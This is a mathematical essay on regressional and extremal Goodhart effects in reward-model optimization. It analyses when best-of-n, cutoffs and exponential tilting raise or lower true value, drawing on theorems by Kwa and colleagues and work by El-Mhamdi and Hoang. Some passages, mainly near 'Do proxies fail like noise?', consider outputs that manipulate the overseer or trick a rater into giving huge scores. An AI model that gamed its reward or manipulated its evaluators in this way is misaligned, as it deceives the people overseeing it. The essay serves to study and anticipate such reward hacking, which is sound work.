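*Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* recounts what the psychologist Cyril Burt called a "time-honoured fallacy", which is to judge an entrance exam by how well it ranks the people admitted through it. The same mistake is easy to make with reward models. A reward model that can barely rank a set of best-of-100 outputs may still have done very well at selecting them.

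Gross and Fleischman's *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated* gives two conditions for the correction. Average performance must be a linear function of the test score, with the same scatter at every score, and selection must depend on the test score alone. The invariance of m(u) requires only the second condition. The correction also requires the first because it extrapolates from admitted students to rejected ones, whose grades nobody has seen. A developer who has labels for ordinary outputs and wants to predict the result of heavy optimization extrapolates in the other direction, from common scores to very high ones, where m(u) may not continue as a straight line.

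The second condition often fails for colleges, because they also consider school grades or interviews. One remedy is to include these other criteria in the calculation. *Predictive validity of admission tests and educational attainment on preclinical academic performance* uses Lawley's correction, which takes the variances and covariances of several selection variables at once, because the medical schools in the study selected on both school grades and a test. This doesn't help if the college also selected on something that nobody recorded. Kennet-Cohen and Bronner (2018) used a method by the economist James Heckman, which models the selection step itself, to examine whether the regression coefficients stay the same in admissions to higher education in Israel.

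### Six theorems and where they need independence

The theorems by Kwa and colleagues fall into two halves. Only the second half assumes that value and error are independent at the base.

| Theorem | Result | Independence at the base? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If a distribution is heavy-tailed, another distribution within any given KL divergence of it, however small, has a mean as high as one likes. | No |
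| 2 | If a quantity is light-tailed, a limit on KL divergence also limits its mean, which returns to the base mean as the divergence goes to 0. | No |
| 3 | Theorem 1 also holds for language-model policies whose scores are heavy-tailed at the base. | No |
| 4 | If V and X are light-tailed and V has no upper limit, average V under exponential tilting grows without limit as β goes to 0. | Yes |
| 5 | If X has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, average V under threshold selection returns to its base level as the cutoff rises. | Yes |
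| 6 | If X has a sufficiently light tail and V has no upper limit, average V under threshold selection grows without limit. | Yes |

Theorems 1 and 3 are about the score alone, and Theorem 2 is about V alone, so none of them depends on how V and X are related. To prove Theorem 3, Kwa and colleagues multiply the probability of each complete answer by a factor that depends only on its score. The KL divergence between two policies is the divergence between their distributions of scores, plus the average divergence between their distributions over answers with the same score. The second part is zero here because answers with the same score keep the same relative probabilities. Raising the scores of whole answers therefore takes no more KL divergence than making the same change to the distribution of scores alone.

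The policies in Theorem 3 are therefore reweightings by score, and their average value is an average of m(u). They raise the total probability of scores above some large t to about c/t, where c is the target gain in average score. This is enough to add c to the average score, because each of those outputs has a score above t. For average value to rise by a similar amount, m(u) would have to grow about as fast as u. A light-tailed V rules this out, because outputs with scores above t are too common before the reweighting to have an average value anywhere near t.

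### Why tilting works when the error is light-tailed

The formal statement of Theorem 4 leaves out independence, although Kwa and colleagues list it as an assumption elsewhere in the paper. The theorem is false without it. If X = −2V, for example, the score is −V, and optimizing the score drives value down. The printed proof is also circular, because its last step uses the limit it is supposed to establish. But a short proof follows from the factorization of exponential weights.

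Since V and X are independent, that factorization makes the tilted distribution of V proportional to p₀(v) · exp(v/β). For any level c, tilting multiplies the probability of outputs with V below c by at most exp(c/β) before normalization, and that of outputs with V above c + 1 by at least exp((c + 1)/β). The odds of the first group against the second therefore shrink by a factor of at least exp(1/β), which grows without limit as β goes to 0. Tilting also raises the relative probability of the better outputs within the first group, so that group's average V does not fall as its probability vanishes. The average of V over all outputs therefore ends up at c or higher in the limit, and since this holds for any c, the average grows without limit.

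The proof needs the tilted distribution to exist for every β, so "light-tailed" in Theorem 4 has to mean lighter than every exponential.

The same factorization shows that average value never falls as β gets smaller. In general, its rate of change with respect to 1/β is the covariance of V and U under the tilted policy, which is Var(V) + Cov(V, X). If V and X are independent at the base, they remain so under tilting, so the second term is zero and the rate is Var(V), which cannot be negative. A developer who could tilt exactly and saw average value peak and then decline could conclude from that alone that V and X were not independent at the base.

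### Why a cutoff can fail or succeed

For threshold selection, the proofs of Theorems 5 and 6 both start from the distribution of V among the outputs that pass a cutoff t. If V and X are independent at the base, its density is proportional to

f(v) · P(X ≥ t − v),

where f is the base density of V. The second factor is the chance that an output of value v gets enough error to pass. The question for both theorems is how much an extra point of value improves that chance.

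If the error is standard normal and the cutoff is 10, an output of value 1 needs an error of 9 to pass, and an output of value 0 needs an error of 10. The output of value 1 is about 15,000 times as likely to pass. If instead the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, the output of value 1 is only 3% more likely to pass at a cutoff of 100, and 0.3% more likely at a cutoff of 1,000. A high cutoff then selects almost entirely for error rather than value.

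Theorem 5 makes this precise for errors that are *subexponential*, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. It means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, the likely cause is a single very large error and not two moderately large ones. V must have a finite mean, and its tail must be lighter than the error's by a factor of more than t. (Formally, t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) must go to 0 for some p above 1.) The proof then picks a distance h that grows with t, but so slowly that P(X ≥ t − h) stays almost equal to P(X ≥ t), and divides the possible values of V into four regions:

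- V below −h. Few base outputs are this bad, and they are less likely to pass than average ones, so the region's contribution vanishes.
- V between −h and h. The chance of passing is nearly the same throughout, so V keeps its base distribution here.
- V between h and t − h. Passing takes a fairly large value and a fairly large error together, which is much rarer than one enormous error.
- V above t − h. Value does nearly all the work by itself, but its tail is too light for this to happen often enough to matter.

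Only the second region survives in the limit. It contains nearly all of the base outputs, so average V returns to its base level.

Theorem 6 covers errors for which P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to 0. Normal errors satisfy this and exponential ones don't. Its proof resembles the one for tilting. Kwa and colleagues compare outputs with V below c to outputs with V above c + 1, and show that the odds are at most

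[ P(X > t − c) / P(X > t − c − 1) ] · [ P(V < c) / P(V > c + 1) ].

The first factor goes to 0 as t grows, and the second stays fixed. The theorem's only conditions on V are that it has a finite mean and no upper limit, so V's tail can be arbitrarily light.

An exponential error falls between the cases the two theorems cover. If the error exceeds x with probability e^(−x), an extra point of value multiplies the chance of passing by e, whatever the cutoff. If V is standard normal, its average among the options that pass therefore levels off at 1 as the cutoff rises.

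Theorems 5 and 6 describe what happens in the limit, but a developer stops optimizing long before that. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with independent value V and error X for n up to 65,536. The standard deviation of value was twice that of error, so the score was a good guide in ordinary conditions. With normal errors, average value rose throughout. With lognormal or Student-t errors, which are both heavy-tailed, it rose at first and then declined. The decline began at an n of around 100 or 1,000 in five of the six cases, and much later in the sixth. With errors from a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, best-of-n never noticeably raised value.

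Selecting on the score makes value and error dependent among the selected outputs, an instance of Berkson's paradox. This doesn't undermine Theorems 5 and 6, because their proofs don't assume independence after selection. The expression f(v) · P(X ≥ t − v) describes the selected outputs, so it already includes this dependence. For any policy that reweights by score, the assumption to examine is that value and error are independent in the base distribution.

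This also narrows down what can explain a failure. Gao and colleagues found that true value, as measured by a stronger reward model, eventually declined as they optimized against a weaker one. Kwa and colleagues found light-tailed scores in the reward models they tested, and suggest that dependence between error and value accounts for the decline. If the errors are also light-tailed, the dependence created by selection is very unlikely to be the cause. Either error and value were already dependent before optimization, or training changed the mix of outputs at a given score.

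### Average value cannot fall below the base

As the coin example illustrated, a weight that never falls as the score rises cannot push average value below its base level when V and X are independent at the base. To see how much value such a weight gains, normalize it so that its base average is 1. The change in average value is then

E[V] − E₀[V] = Cov₀(V, w(U)) = Cov₀(V, g(V)),

where g(v) = E₀[w(v + X)] is the average weight of outputs with value v. The second equality is the step that uses independence. The covariance is never negative, because g never falls as v rises.

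Developers can test for dependence between value and error at the base by having experts label best-of-n outputs and comparing their average value with that of ordinary base outputs. If the best-of-n average is lower by more than sampling error can explain, value and error were not independent. Best-of-n suits this test better than a trained model, which could also do worse than the base because training changed the mix of outputs at each score.

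Experts can label outputs pass or fail instead of measuring V on a numerical scale, because selection multiplies the density of V by g(v). This shifts the whole distribution of V upwards, so the share of outputs above any quality bar cannot fall. If independence holds separately for each prompt, the result also holds for the average over prompts.

Passing the test doesn't establish independence, because many dependent errors also leave average value above the base. A decline from a peak doesn't rule out independence either, at least for best-of-n, because independent heavy-tailed errors produce that pattern.

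The result also depends on the weights never decreasing as the score rises. Suppose V is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 9, and X is 0 or 10 with equal probability, independently of V. The average of V is 4.5 under the base distribution.

| Outputs kept | Average V |
|---|---|
| Score of 5 or more | 5.3 |
| Score of 9 or more | 4.9 |
| Score of 10 or more | 4.5 |
| Score of 15 or more | 7.0 |
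| Score of 10, 11 or 12 only | 1.0 |

No cutoff gives an average below 4.5, though raising the cutoff sometimes lowers the average. Keeping only outputs within a band of scores can give an average well below the base. An output that scores 9 has a true value of 9, but one that scores 10 has a true value of 0, so m(u) drops sharply between the two. A developer who discards the highest scores because they look suspicious is keeping a band, so the guarantee no longer applies.

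### When a higher score means higher value

The statistician Bradley Efron gave a sufficient condition in 1965 for m(u) not to drop like that. If two independent variables have log-concave densities, such as normal, exponential or uniform densities, then a larger sum makes larger values of each variable more likely. Saumard and Wellner (2017), in *Efron's monotonicity property for measures on $\mathbb{R}^2$*, give a new proof and point out that if only one of the variables is log-concave, the *other* one still rises with the sum. So m(u) never falls if the error is log-concave and independent of V, whatever the distribution of V.

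Let f be the density of V and q the density of the error. Given a score of u, the conditional density of V at v is proportional to f(v) · q(u − v). Moving to a higher score u′ multiplies this density by a constant times q(u′ − v) / q(u − v). If log q is concave, this ratio never falls as v rises, so the higher score shifts the distribution of V upwards or leaves it unchanged.

Saumard and Wellner's earlier review, *Log-concavity and strong log-concavity* (2014), notes that the same conclusion holds for whole-number variables if the square of each probability is at least the product of its two neighbours. The coin flips satisfy this condition, which is why m(u) rose steadily from 0 to 1/2 to 1.

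Heavy-tailed errors fail the condition because a log-concave density must fall at least exponentially fast. Errors that form separate clusters, such as 0 and 10 in the example above, also fail it. The error that equals 100 for one output in a million and 0 otherwise is a more extreme case of clustering. With a standard normal V, an output that scores 5 has a true value of 5, but an output that scores 98 almost certainly has a true value of −2.

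If m(u) never falls, a higher cutoff or a larger n never lowers average value, because both shift the distribution of scores upwards. That makes the labeling test more sensitive. If a developer has good reason to think that the error is log-concave, any real decline in average value as n grows would show that value and error were dependent at the base, even if average value stayed above the base.

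### Correlations and harm

In the normal example, the correlation between value and error went to −1 while average value grew without limit. Other tails give other combinations of correlation and average value. The table gives three cases in which V and X are independent and a cutoff t rises without limit. A tail of 1/x³ means the variable exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x above 1.

| Base distributions | Correlation of V and X | Correlation of V and U | Average V |
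|---|---|---|---|
| Both standard normal | goes to −1 | goes to 0, as 1.4/t | grows as t/2 |
| Both with tails of 1/x³ | goes to −0.6 | goes to 0.45 | grows as 0.75t |
| V standard normal, X with a tail of 1/x³ | goes to 0, as −1.7/t | goes to 0, as −0.58/t | returns to 0, its base level |

Value and error are most strongly dependent in the first row, where optimization works well. The dependence disappears in the third row, where optimization achieves nothing in the limit.

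In the second row, an output that passes a high cutoff almost always does so because either its value V or its error X is huge, with equal probability, while the other is negligible by comparison. The huge component is about t times a variable P that exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for which E[P] = 3/2 and E[P²] = 3. In units of t, V has mean 3/4 and variance 3/2 − 9/16 = 15/16, and so does X. The product of V and X is negligible, so their covariance is −(3/4)² = −9/16. Dividing by the variance, 15/16, gives a correlation of −0.6. On average, half of the score is value, as in the normal case, but the score of a single selected output is almost always nearly all value or nearly all error.

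In the third row, V keeps almost exactly its base distribution, with a variance near 1. An output of value v passes only if its error exceeds t − v, and errors above that level average (3/2)(t − v). Each extra point of value therefore lowers the average error by 1.5, and the covariance of V and X is about −1.5. The standard deviation of the errors is about 0.87t, so the correlation is −1.5/(0.87t), or about −1.7/t. This approximation is already good at a modest cutoff of t = 20, where the exact correlation is −0.087 and the average V is 0.15.

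The correlation between value and the score has the same problem. It goes to 0 in both the first row and the third, although value grows without limit in one and returns to its base level in the other.

### Weak and strong Goodhart

El-Mhamdi and Hoang base their definitions on the correlation between value and score among the top-scoring outputs. They call the effect *weak* if this correlation goes to 0 as selection gets stricter and *strong* if it becomes negative. Since the average of V at each score is m(u), the covariance behind that correlation is

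Cov(V, U) = Cov(m(U), U),

with both sides computed among the selected outputs. So the correlation is positive where m(u) mostly rises over the selected scores, negative where it mostly falls, and zero where it is flat. Their main cases are easy to read this way.

Suppose V is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential with a mean of 0.2. For scores above 1, the density of V is proportional to e^(5v), so the mean value m(u) is constant at about 0.81. Keeping the top 20% of outputs raises average value from 0.5 to 0.81, and keeping only the top millionth also gives 0.81. Among outputs scoring above 1, the correlation between score and value is exactly zero. This is weak Goodhart in the sense that further optimization doesn't raise average value.

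If V and X are both normal, the correlation also goes to 0, so the definition counts this as weak Goodhart too (El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it "very weak"). But m(u) is a rising straight line, so more selection always brings more value. The correlation falls because the selected scores bunch together while the scatter of V around the line stays the same. This is range restriction, and it would be Burt's fallacy to conclude from it that the score is no longer useful. Majka and El-Mhamdi later used the term *benign* Goodhart for cases where the correlation vanishes but value still rises to its maximum. They judge the outcome by average value as well as correlation, which is safer.

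Strong Goodhart appears when the error follows a power law. Let V be uniform between 0 and 1 again, and let the error's density fall as x^(−3.5). Once the score is too high to reach without a sizeable error, whatever the value of V, m(u) declines steadily, from 0.94 at a score of 1.1 to 0.69 at 2 and 0.53 at 10. El-Mhamdi and Hoang attribute the negative correlation to how far outputs overshoot the cutoff. A worse output needs a larger error to pass, and power-law errors that exceed a level tend to exceed it by an amount proportional to that level. The worse outputs that pass therefore tend to score higher than the better ones.

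When errors are independent of true value, strong Goodhart can lower average value from its peak but not below its starting level, because a higher true value never makes an option less likely to pass the cutoff. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example, average value climbs almost to 1, falls sharply, and ends at 0.5, where it started.

In one of their simulations, with a uniform V and a lognormal error, average value rose, fell and then rose again to a new high, though they warn that the computation may be unreliable. Theorem 5 covers this case because lognormal errors are subexponential and V is bounded. So even if the second rise is real, average value must eventually fall back toward 0.5.

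For the power-law case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest that even with a base correlation of 0.99 between score and value, selecting fewer than the top 14% of outputs can be counterproductive, and that selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures depend heavily on the assumed tails. If value and error are both normal with a base correlation of 0.99, m(u) is about 0.98u and no cutoff is too strict. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also tried giving value a power-law tail lighter than the error's. The decline then began only at around the top one in four million outputs, while their rule of thumb would have put it near the top one in 256.

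## Dependence hidden in the rare outputs of the base distribution

Developers can check whether V and X are independent only on outputs they have sampled, and a strong optimizer favours much rarer outputs. V and X can therefore look independent in every sample small enough to label, yet be strongly dependent among the outputs the optimized policy produces.

### One output in a million

Let the true value V and the proxy error X be independent standard normal variables, except that one output in a million has X = 20 and V = −10. These rare outputs are terrible, but their proxy score, V + X, is 10. Over the whole base distribution, the correlation between V and X is about −0.0002.

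| Cutoff | Share of base outputs that pass | Rare outputs among those that pass | Average V | Average V if the rare outputs did not exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.23% | 0.04% | 2.20 | 2.21 |
| 5 | 0.02% | 0.5% | 2.61 | 2.68 |
| 6 | 12 in a million | 8% | 2.06 | 3.15 |
| 7 | 1.4 in a million | 73% | −6.3 | 3.63 |
| 8 | 1.0 in a million | 99% | −9.9 | 4.12 |

The rare outputs make almost no difference up to a cutoff of 5. By a cutoff of 8, they make up nearly all the outputs that pass, because ordinary outputs score above 8 less than once in a hundred million draws. The average value at a given score, m(u), is u/2 everywhere except at a score of exactly 10, where it is −10.

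A cutoff above 10 would remove the rare outputs, and average V would then grow without limit, as it does for independent variables under Theorem 6. Fewer than one base output in a trillion scores that high, though, so the limiting result holds here but has no practical use.

Exponential tilting, which got more value than a cutoff when V and X were independent, does worse here. A cutoff of 5 gives the same weight to an output that scores 10 as to one that scores 6, whereas tilting always gives more weight to the 10. Average V peaks at about 2.7 with a cutoff but at 0.92 with tilting, near β = 0.96. With tilting, it doesn't rise above 0.92 until β falls below 0.12, which takes more than 40 nats.

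Tilting also shows that this dependence differs from Berkson's. At β = 0.6, about half of the tilted policy's outputs are the rare kind, and the correlation between V and X is −0.99. Tilting keeps independent variables independent, so all of this dependence was already in the base distribution, and optimization revealed it by making the rare outputs common.

With a cutoff, Berkson's effect is easy to confuse with the effect of the rare outputs. At a cutoff of 8, the correlation would be −0.95 from Berkson's effect alone, and it is almost exactly −1 with the rare outputs. The average value differs much more, at 4.1 with Berkson's effect alone and −9.9 with the rare outputs. Berkson's effect alone can't push the average value below the base level of 0.

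### How many samples would reveal it

A sample of 10,000 base outputs has a 1% chance of containing at least one of the rare outputs. The sample would need about 700,000 outputs for a 50% chance and 3 million for a 95% chance. Detecting the correlation would take far more, because the standard error of its estimate is about 1/√N for N labelled outputs. Distinguishing a correlation of −0.0002 from zero therefore takes about a hundred million labels.

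Fortunately, experts don't need to label all 3 million. The scorer can rank them cheaply, and the rare outputs will be at the very top, mixed with perhaps one ordinary output that scores above 7. Labelling the ten highest-scoring outputs would be enough. The expensive part is generating the sample, and a developer who runs best-of-n with a large n is already doing that. (At n = 60,000, the largest that Gao and colleagues tried, best-of-n would return one of these rare outputs 6% of the time.)

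If N random base outputs contain no example of some failure, then with 95% confidence the failure's base probability is below about 3/N. So even if 10,000 labeled outputs contain no example, the failure could still occur in 0.03% of outputs, and any selection stricter than the top 0.03% could consist entirely of such failures.

Because sampling is inefficient in the extreme tail, Kwa and colleagues searched directly for token sequences that a reward model scores highly. The best sequence they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the base model, so sampling would effectively never produce it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the base model and would gain almost no reward. This is reassuring about that sequence, but they could search only a tiny part of the space of over 10²⁰⁰⁰ sequences.

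### How close to independence is close enough?

In the one-in-a-million example, every event's base probability is within two in a million of what independence would give. Whether that is close enough depends on how hard one selects, because keeping a fraction q of the outputs can multiply the discrepancy by 1/q. This factor is about 430 at a cutoff of 4, where the discrepancy stays below a tenth of a percent, but it is nearly a million at a cutoff of 8.

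A limit result that assumes V and the error X are independent can fail if they are only approximately independent, however close the approximation. Suppose a fraction ε of outputs have V = −10 and a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, while for all other outputs V and X are independent standard normals. The outputs in the small group typically score about −10, so they look harmless. But their scores have a standard deviation of 3, against about 1.4 for the other outputs, and the wider of two normal distributions always has the higher density far enough into the upper tail. As the cutoff rises, the average V of the outputs above it therefore approaches −10, however small ε is, even though all the errors are light-tailed.

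When ε is one in a million, this takeover happens at a cutoff of about 13, which only about one output in 10²⁰ passes. No developer will select hard enough to reach the terrible limit in this example. In the previous example, the limit was fine but there was a disaster before it. A developer who relied on a theorem about limits would have drawn the wrong conclusion in both cases.

### Do proxies fail like noise?

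One reviewer of the early write-up of these theorems thought that assuming independence made the model too much of a toy for most applications. The reviewer argued that people worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy behaves differently in different domains. Smiles on human-looking faces are ordinarily a sign of happy humans, but not in a world that contains many more lifelike dummies than people. Similarly, a smart expert can ordinarily judge a research proposal accurately, but if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation, the expert's opinion stops tracking its quality altogether. The reviewer did not expect the resulting error to look anything like independent noise.

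The one-in-a-million example is a small version of this objection. It has two domains. V and X are independent within each, so all the dependence comes from the difference between the domains. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a change of regime.

The theorists had already conceded much of this in replies to other critics. They assumed independence because they had set out to study regressional Goodhart. Earlier work had formalized extremal Goodhart, and they found it more interesting that things can go wrong even when error and value don't conflict. They added that extremal Goodhart was probably more important overall, but that they couldn't find a simple assumption about dependence.

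They agreed that independence is a strong assumption but gave an argument for it. Some features of a plan make it better and raise its rating, while others, such as sophisticated vocabulary or an optimistic tone, raise only the rating. An output with an enormous error probably contains something like a trick that gets the overseer to type a very large number into the rating box, and it isn't obvious why such a trick would make the plan itself better or worse.

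Suppose instead that one output in a million still has an error of 20, but its value is standard normal, like that of the other outputs. At a cutoff of 8, about 99% of the outputs that pass still do so because of the huge error, and their average V is 0.03, compared with −9.9 in the original example. Optimization fails in both cases, but when error and value are independent, average value falls back only to its base level, not below it.

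The disagreement is therefore about what high-error outputs are like. The argument from tricks is fairly convincing when the trick could be added to any plan without making it worse. It is less convincing for the manipulative proposal, since a text devoted to manipulating the judge probably has less of everything else. One of the theorists later took much the same view, expecting that error and value would not be independent in practice and that the outcome would depend mostly on how good the outputs with extremely high error are.

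Kwa and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to build reward models whose errors lie in directions "orthogonal to human preferences", so that high-scoring answers don't have lower value. This independence by design would have to hold among outputs that nobody has sampled, where it is hardest to test.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, give a general reason to expect trouble in rare outputs. A scorer learns from a finite sample, and most functions that fit the sample are wrong somewhere outside it. For example, a vision model that has learned to recognize insects partly by the leaves behind them works until an insect appears on another background. They conclude that the gap between proxy and intention is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions under which strong optimization is safe, that strong optimization plausibly lowers true value by default, and that nobody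 can tell in advance when the value will start to fall.

The last claim fits the example well. With 10,000 labelled outputs, a developer cannot know that the trouble starts between cutoffs of 5 and 7. The qualifier "in advance" is needed, though, because a developer who raises the cutoff gradually and labels the outputs that pass would see average value stall before it collapsed. The claim about the default is weaker. Finite data explain why a scorer makes large errors on unfamiliar outputs, but value falls below the base distribution's average only if those outputs are also worse than ordinary ones, which needs a separate argument.

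### Unbiased errors

Without independence, it is not enough to assume that the error is unbiased and light-tailed at every level of value. The earlier example from a footnote by Kwa and colleagues shows this with a standard normal V and errors (of variance 4) only where V lies between −1 and 1.

As the cutoff rises, average V in that example tends to 1 and not, as the footnote has it, to 0. An output can pass a high cutoff t in two ways. It can have V ≥ t and no error, which has a probability of roughly exp(−t²/2). Or it can have V between −1 and 1 and a large error, which is far more likely, at roughly exp(−(t − 1)²/8). Among outputs that pass in the second way, the density of V is proportional to

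exp(−v²/2) · P(X ≥ t − v) ≈ exp(−v²/2) · exp(−(t − v)²/8),

leaving out a factor that changes slowly. Collecting the terms that contain v gives exp(tv/4 − 5v²/8). As t grows, the first term dominates, and V piles up at the top of the interval. At a cutoff of 10, for instance, an output with V = 1 is about twelve times as likely to get through as one with V = 0. A limit of 0 would be right if the error inside the interval were heavy-tailed, because at high cutoffs the two would then be almost equally likely to pass.

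| Cutoff | Average V in the footnote's example | Average V if the error had variance 4 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 2.09 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 20.0 |

As expected, the footnote's scorer, which makes fewer mistakes, is the better of the two at a cutoff of 1. Its advantage is gone by a cutoff of 4, which 1.8% of outputs pass. No developer will see the limit itself, because fewer than one output in two million passes a cutoff of 10.

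The result is much worse if the scorer is instead noisy only when V lies between −2 and −1. The same calculation puts the limit at the upper end of the interval, now −1. At a cutoff of 6, average V is −1.26, well below the base average of 0. A developer would have done better not to optimize, even though the error is still unbiased and light-tailed.

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* is a technical post with an early version of the theorems. One of its exercises goes further and shows that an unbiased error can make selected outputs worse than random ones whenever V has a finite mean and no lower limit. For example, let V be standard normal, and let the score equal V whenever V ≥ 0. When V is negative, let the error be plus or minus |V| + e^|V| with equal probability. Half of the negative outputs then score e^|V|, so among them the worst outputs score highest. A cutoff of 4 keeps the top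 4% of outputs, and their average value is −1.84. As the cutoff rises, their average value falls without limit.

The post leaves the reader a harder version of the problem, in which the variance of the error must stay below a fixed bound for every true value V. One solution is an error that rarely overrates low-value outputs, but does so by a large amount. Let M = |V| + e^|V|. When V is negative, let the error be M with probability 1/(1 + M²) and −1/M otherwise. This error has mean 0 and variance 1 for every negative V. At a cutoff of 20, one output in 600,000 passes, and the average V among those outputs is about −3.2.

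These examples all work because which outputs pass a high cutoff depends on the upper tail of the error at each level of value, and the mean and variance constrain that tail only weakly. Selection cannot bring average value below the base distribution's average if a better output is always at least as likely as a worse one to pass any given cutoff. This assumption is weaker than independence, and the earlier proof used independence only to get it. But it has to hold at high cutoffs too, so a sample of ordinary outputs can't establish it, just as it can't establish independence.

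### When V and X are jointly normal

Majka and El-Mhamdi drop independence in two specific models. In the first, V and X are jointly normal with mean zero, variances a and b, and covariance c. For a high cutoff t, the average value of the outputs that pass is approximately

t · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

If the variance of value, a, is larger than the variance of error, b, then average value grows without limit whatever their covariance, c. This is because the size of c is at most √(ab), which is less than a, so a + c is always positive.

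Without that assumption the result can reverse. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −1/4, so value falls by an average of a quarter of a point for each extra point of score. But the score and the value then have a correlation of −0.35 among ordinary outputs, which a hundred labels would probably reveal. Jointly normal variables have the same straight-line relationship at every score, so any dependence between them at high scores is also present among ordinary outputs.

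This makes the normal model a poor guide to light tails in general. Majka and El-Mhamdi summarize their result as showing that dependence doesn't change the nature of the Goodhart effect when value and error are both light-tailed. The footnote's example is a counterexample. Both variables are light-tailed, and value varies more on the whole range than the limit of 1 would suggest, yet dependence caps growth that would otherwise be unlimited.

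They also report that negative covariance improves average value and positive covariance reduces it. This is true at a fixed score when a > b, but a developer usually fixes the strength of selection instead of the score. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, average value at a given score is 0.78 times the score if the covariance is −0.3 and 0.62 times the score if it is +0.3. But negative covariance also narrows the spread of scores, so a given high score is rarer. Among outputs exactly three standard deviations above the average score, average value is 2.2 with the negative covariance and 2.7 with the positive one.

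### An error that is largest on the worst outputs

Their second model is the exponential example mentioned earlier, in which average value falls to its minimum. V is exponential with mean 1, and in the simplest scaling the error is

X = (1 + E/V)^(1/k),

where E is another exponential variable, independent of V. The error then exceeds x with probability 1/x^k, so a larger k means a lighter tail (though still a heavy one by the usual definition).

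Given that the error exceeds x, V is again exponential, with mean 1/x^k. Error makes up nearly all of an extreme score, so for large t the average value at a cutoff t is about 1/t^k. A lighter tail has a larger k, so average value falls faster as t grows.

The result is correct as a limit, but it is visible only at very high cutoffs. The table gives the average value for two error tails.

| Cutoff | Error tail 1/x² | Error tail 1/x⁴ |
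|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 0.018 |
| 30 | 0.0011 | 0.0000075 |

At a cutoff of 10, the lighter tail is far better because large errors are rare enough that about half of the outputs that pass do so because of their value. The heavier tail becomes better only at a cutoff of about 23.

Even then, the lighter tail lowers value more only when the tails are compared at the same score. The average value of outputs whose error exceeds x is 1/x^k, which is also the probability that an error exceeds x. The fraction q of outputs with the largest errors therefore has an average value of q for every k. Changing k stretches or compresses the errors without changing which outputs have the largest ones. A cutoff of 30 is much stricter when the tail is lighter, because it keeps about one output in 800,000 instead of one in 900.

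The dependence in this model is also easy to find with a few dozen labelled outputs. The correlation between the logarithms of V and E/V is −0.71, so the scorer overrates the worst answers most.

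## Policies that change which outputs carry a given score

An optimizer that only reweights outputs by score doesn't change m(u), the average true value of outputs with score u. A trained policy can change m(u), and then average true value can fall below its level under the base policy, even if proxy error and true value were independent there.

Take the two fair coins again, with V and X independent and each equal to 0 or 1. Suppose training produces a policy that scores 1 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3, and every score of 1 comes from error alone.

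| V | X | U | Base | After keeping U ≥ 1 | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| | | Average score | 1 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| | | Average V | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The cutoff and the trained policy produce the same distribution of scores, but the cutoff raises average value from 1/2 to 2/3, while the trained policy lowers it to 1/3. Heavy tails don't cause this drop, since the error X never exceeds 1. Dependence between value and error doesn't cause it either. The two are independent before training, and they remain independent afterward because X is then always 1, and a constant is independent of everything.

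### Splitting the KL divergence

The chain rule for KL divergence, which Kwa and colleagues used to prove Theorem 3, separates the two things that a policy can change:

KL(p ‖ p₀) = KL(p_U ‖ p₀_U) + Σ p(u) · KL( p(· | u) ‖ p₀(· | u) ).

The first term compares the distributions of scores. The second, D, compares the mixtures of outputs at each score and averages the result over the new policy's scores. Reweighting by score keeps D at zero. For the trained coin policy, the first term is 0.288 nats, the same as for the cutoff. At a score of 1, the base divides its probability evenly between two outputs and the trained policy puts it all on one, which contributes log 2 = 0.693 nats. The trained policy scores 1 two thirds of the time, so D is 0.462 nats.

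D limits how far training can move average value away from what reweighting by score would give. Suppose that V at each score is *sub-Gaussian* with variance s², meaning that for every t

E₀[ exp( t(V − m(u)) ) | u ] ≤ exp(t²s²/2).

(Roughly, extreme values are no more common than for a normal variable with that variance.) The argument behind Aouad and colleagues' limit on true reward then works inside a single score level, with V − m(u) as the reward. If the divergence at score u is D(u), the average of V there can rise by at most s · √(2D(u)), and the same argument with −V limits the fall. Because the square root is concave, averaging over scores gives an overall limit of

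s · √(2D).

When V and X are independent standard normals, V has variance 1/2 at a given score, so a change of one nat within score levels can raise or lower average V by 1. The 3.78 nats of tilting described earlier raised average V by 1.94, and undoing that gain takes another 3.78 nats. Under the resulting policy, average X is 3.89 higher than at the start and average V is unchanged. If V always lies between 0 and 1, s is at most 1/2 for any distribution, and a D of 0.02 nats can change average V by no more than 0.1.

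A reward model's scores are real numbers, so two answers rarely tie exactly, and a level containing only one answer has no mixture to change. A developer therefore has to group the scores into narrow bins. Tilting itself shifts probability slightly towards the top of each bin, but with bins of width w this adds at most (w/β)²/8 to D, or 0.005 nats when w = 0.1 and β = 0.5. The developer can then estimate the total KL divergence from the log-probabilities of sampled answers, subtract the divergence between the binned score distributions, and check whether the remainder is much larger than this bound. A large remainder shows that training did something other than reweight answers by score, but it doesn't show that value changed, because the extra divergence may come from changes in punctuation.

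### The exact optimum leaves ties in proportion

Changing the base policy's mixture of outputs at a given score never raises the KL-penalized objective. Replacing any policy's mixture at each score with the base policy's leaves the expected score unchanged and lowers the KL divergence by D, so the objective rises by βD. An exact optimum must therefore have D = 0. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum by calculus as exponential tilting, which also gives outputs with equal scores the same relative probabilities as the base policy.

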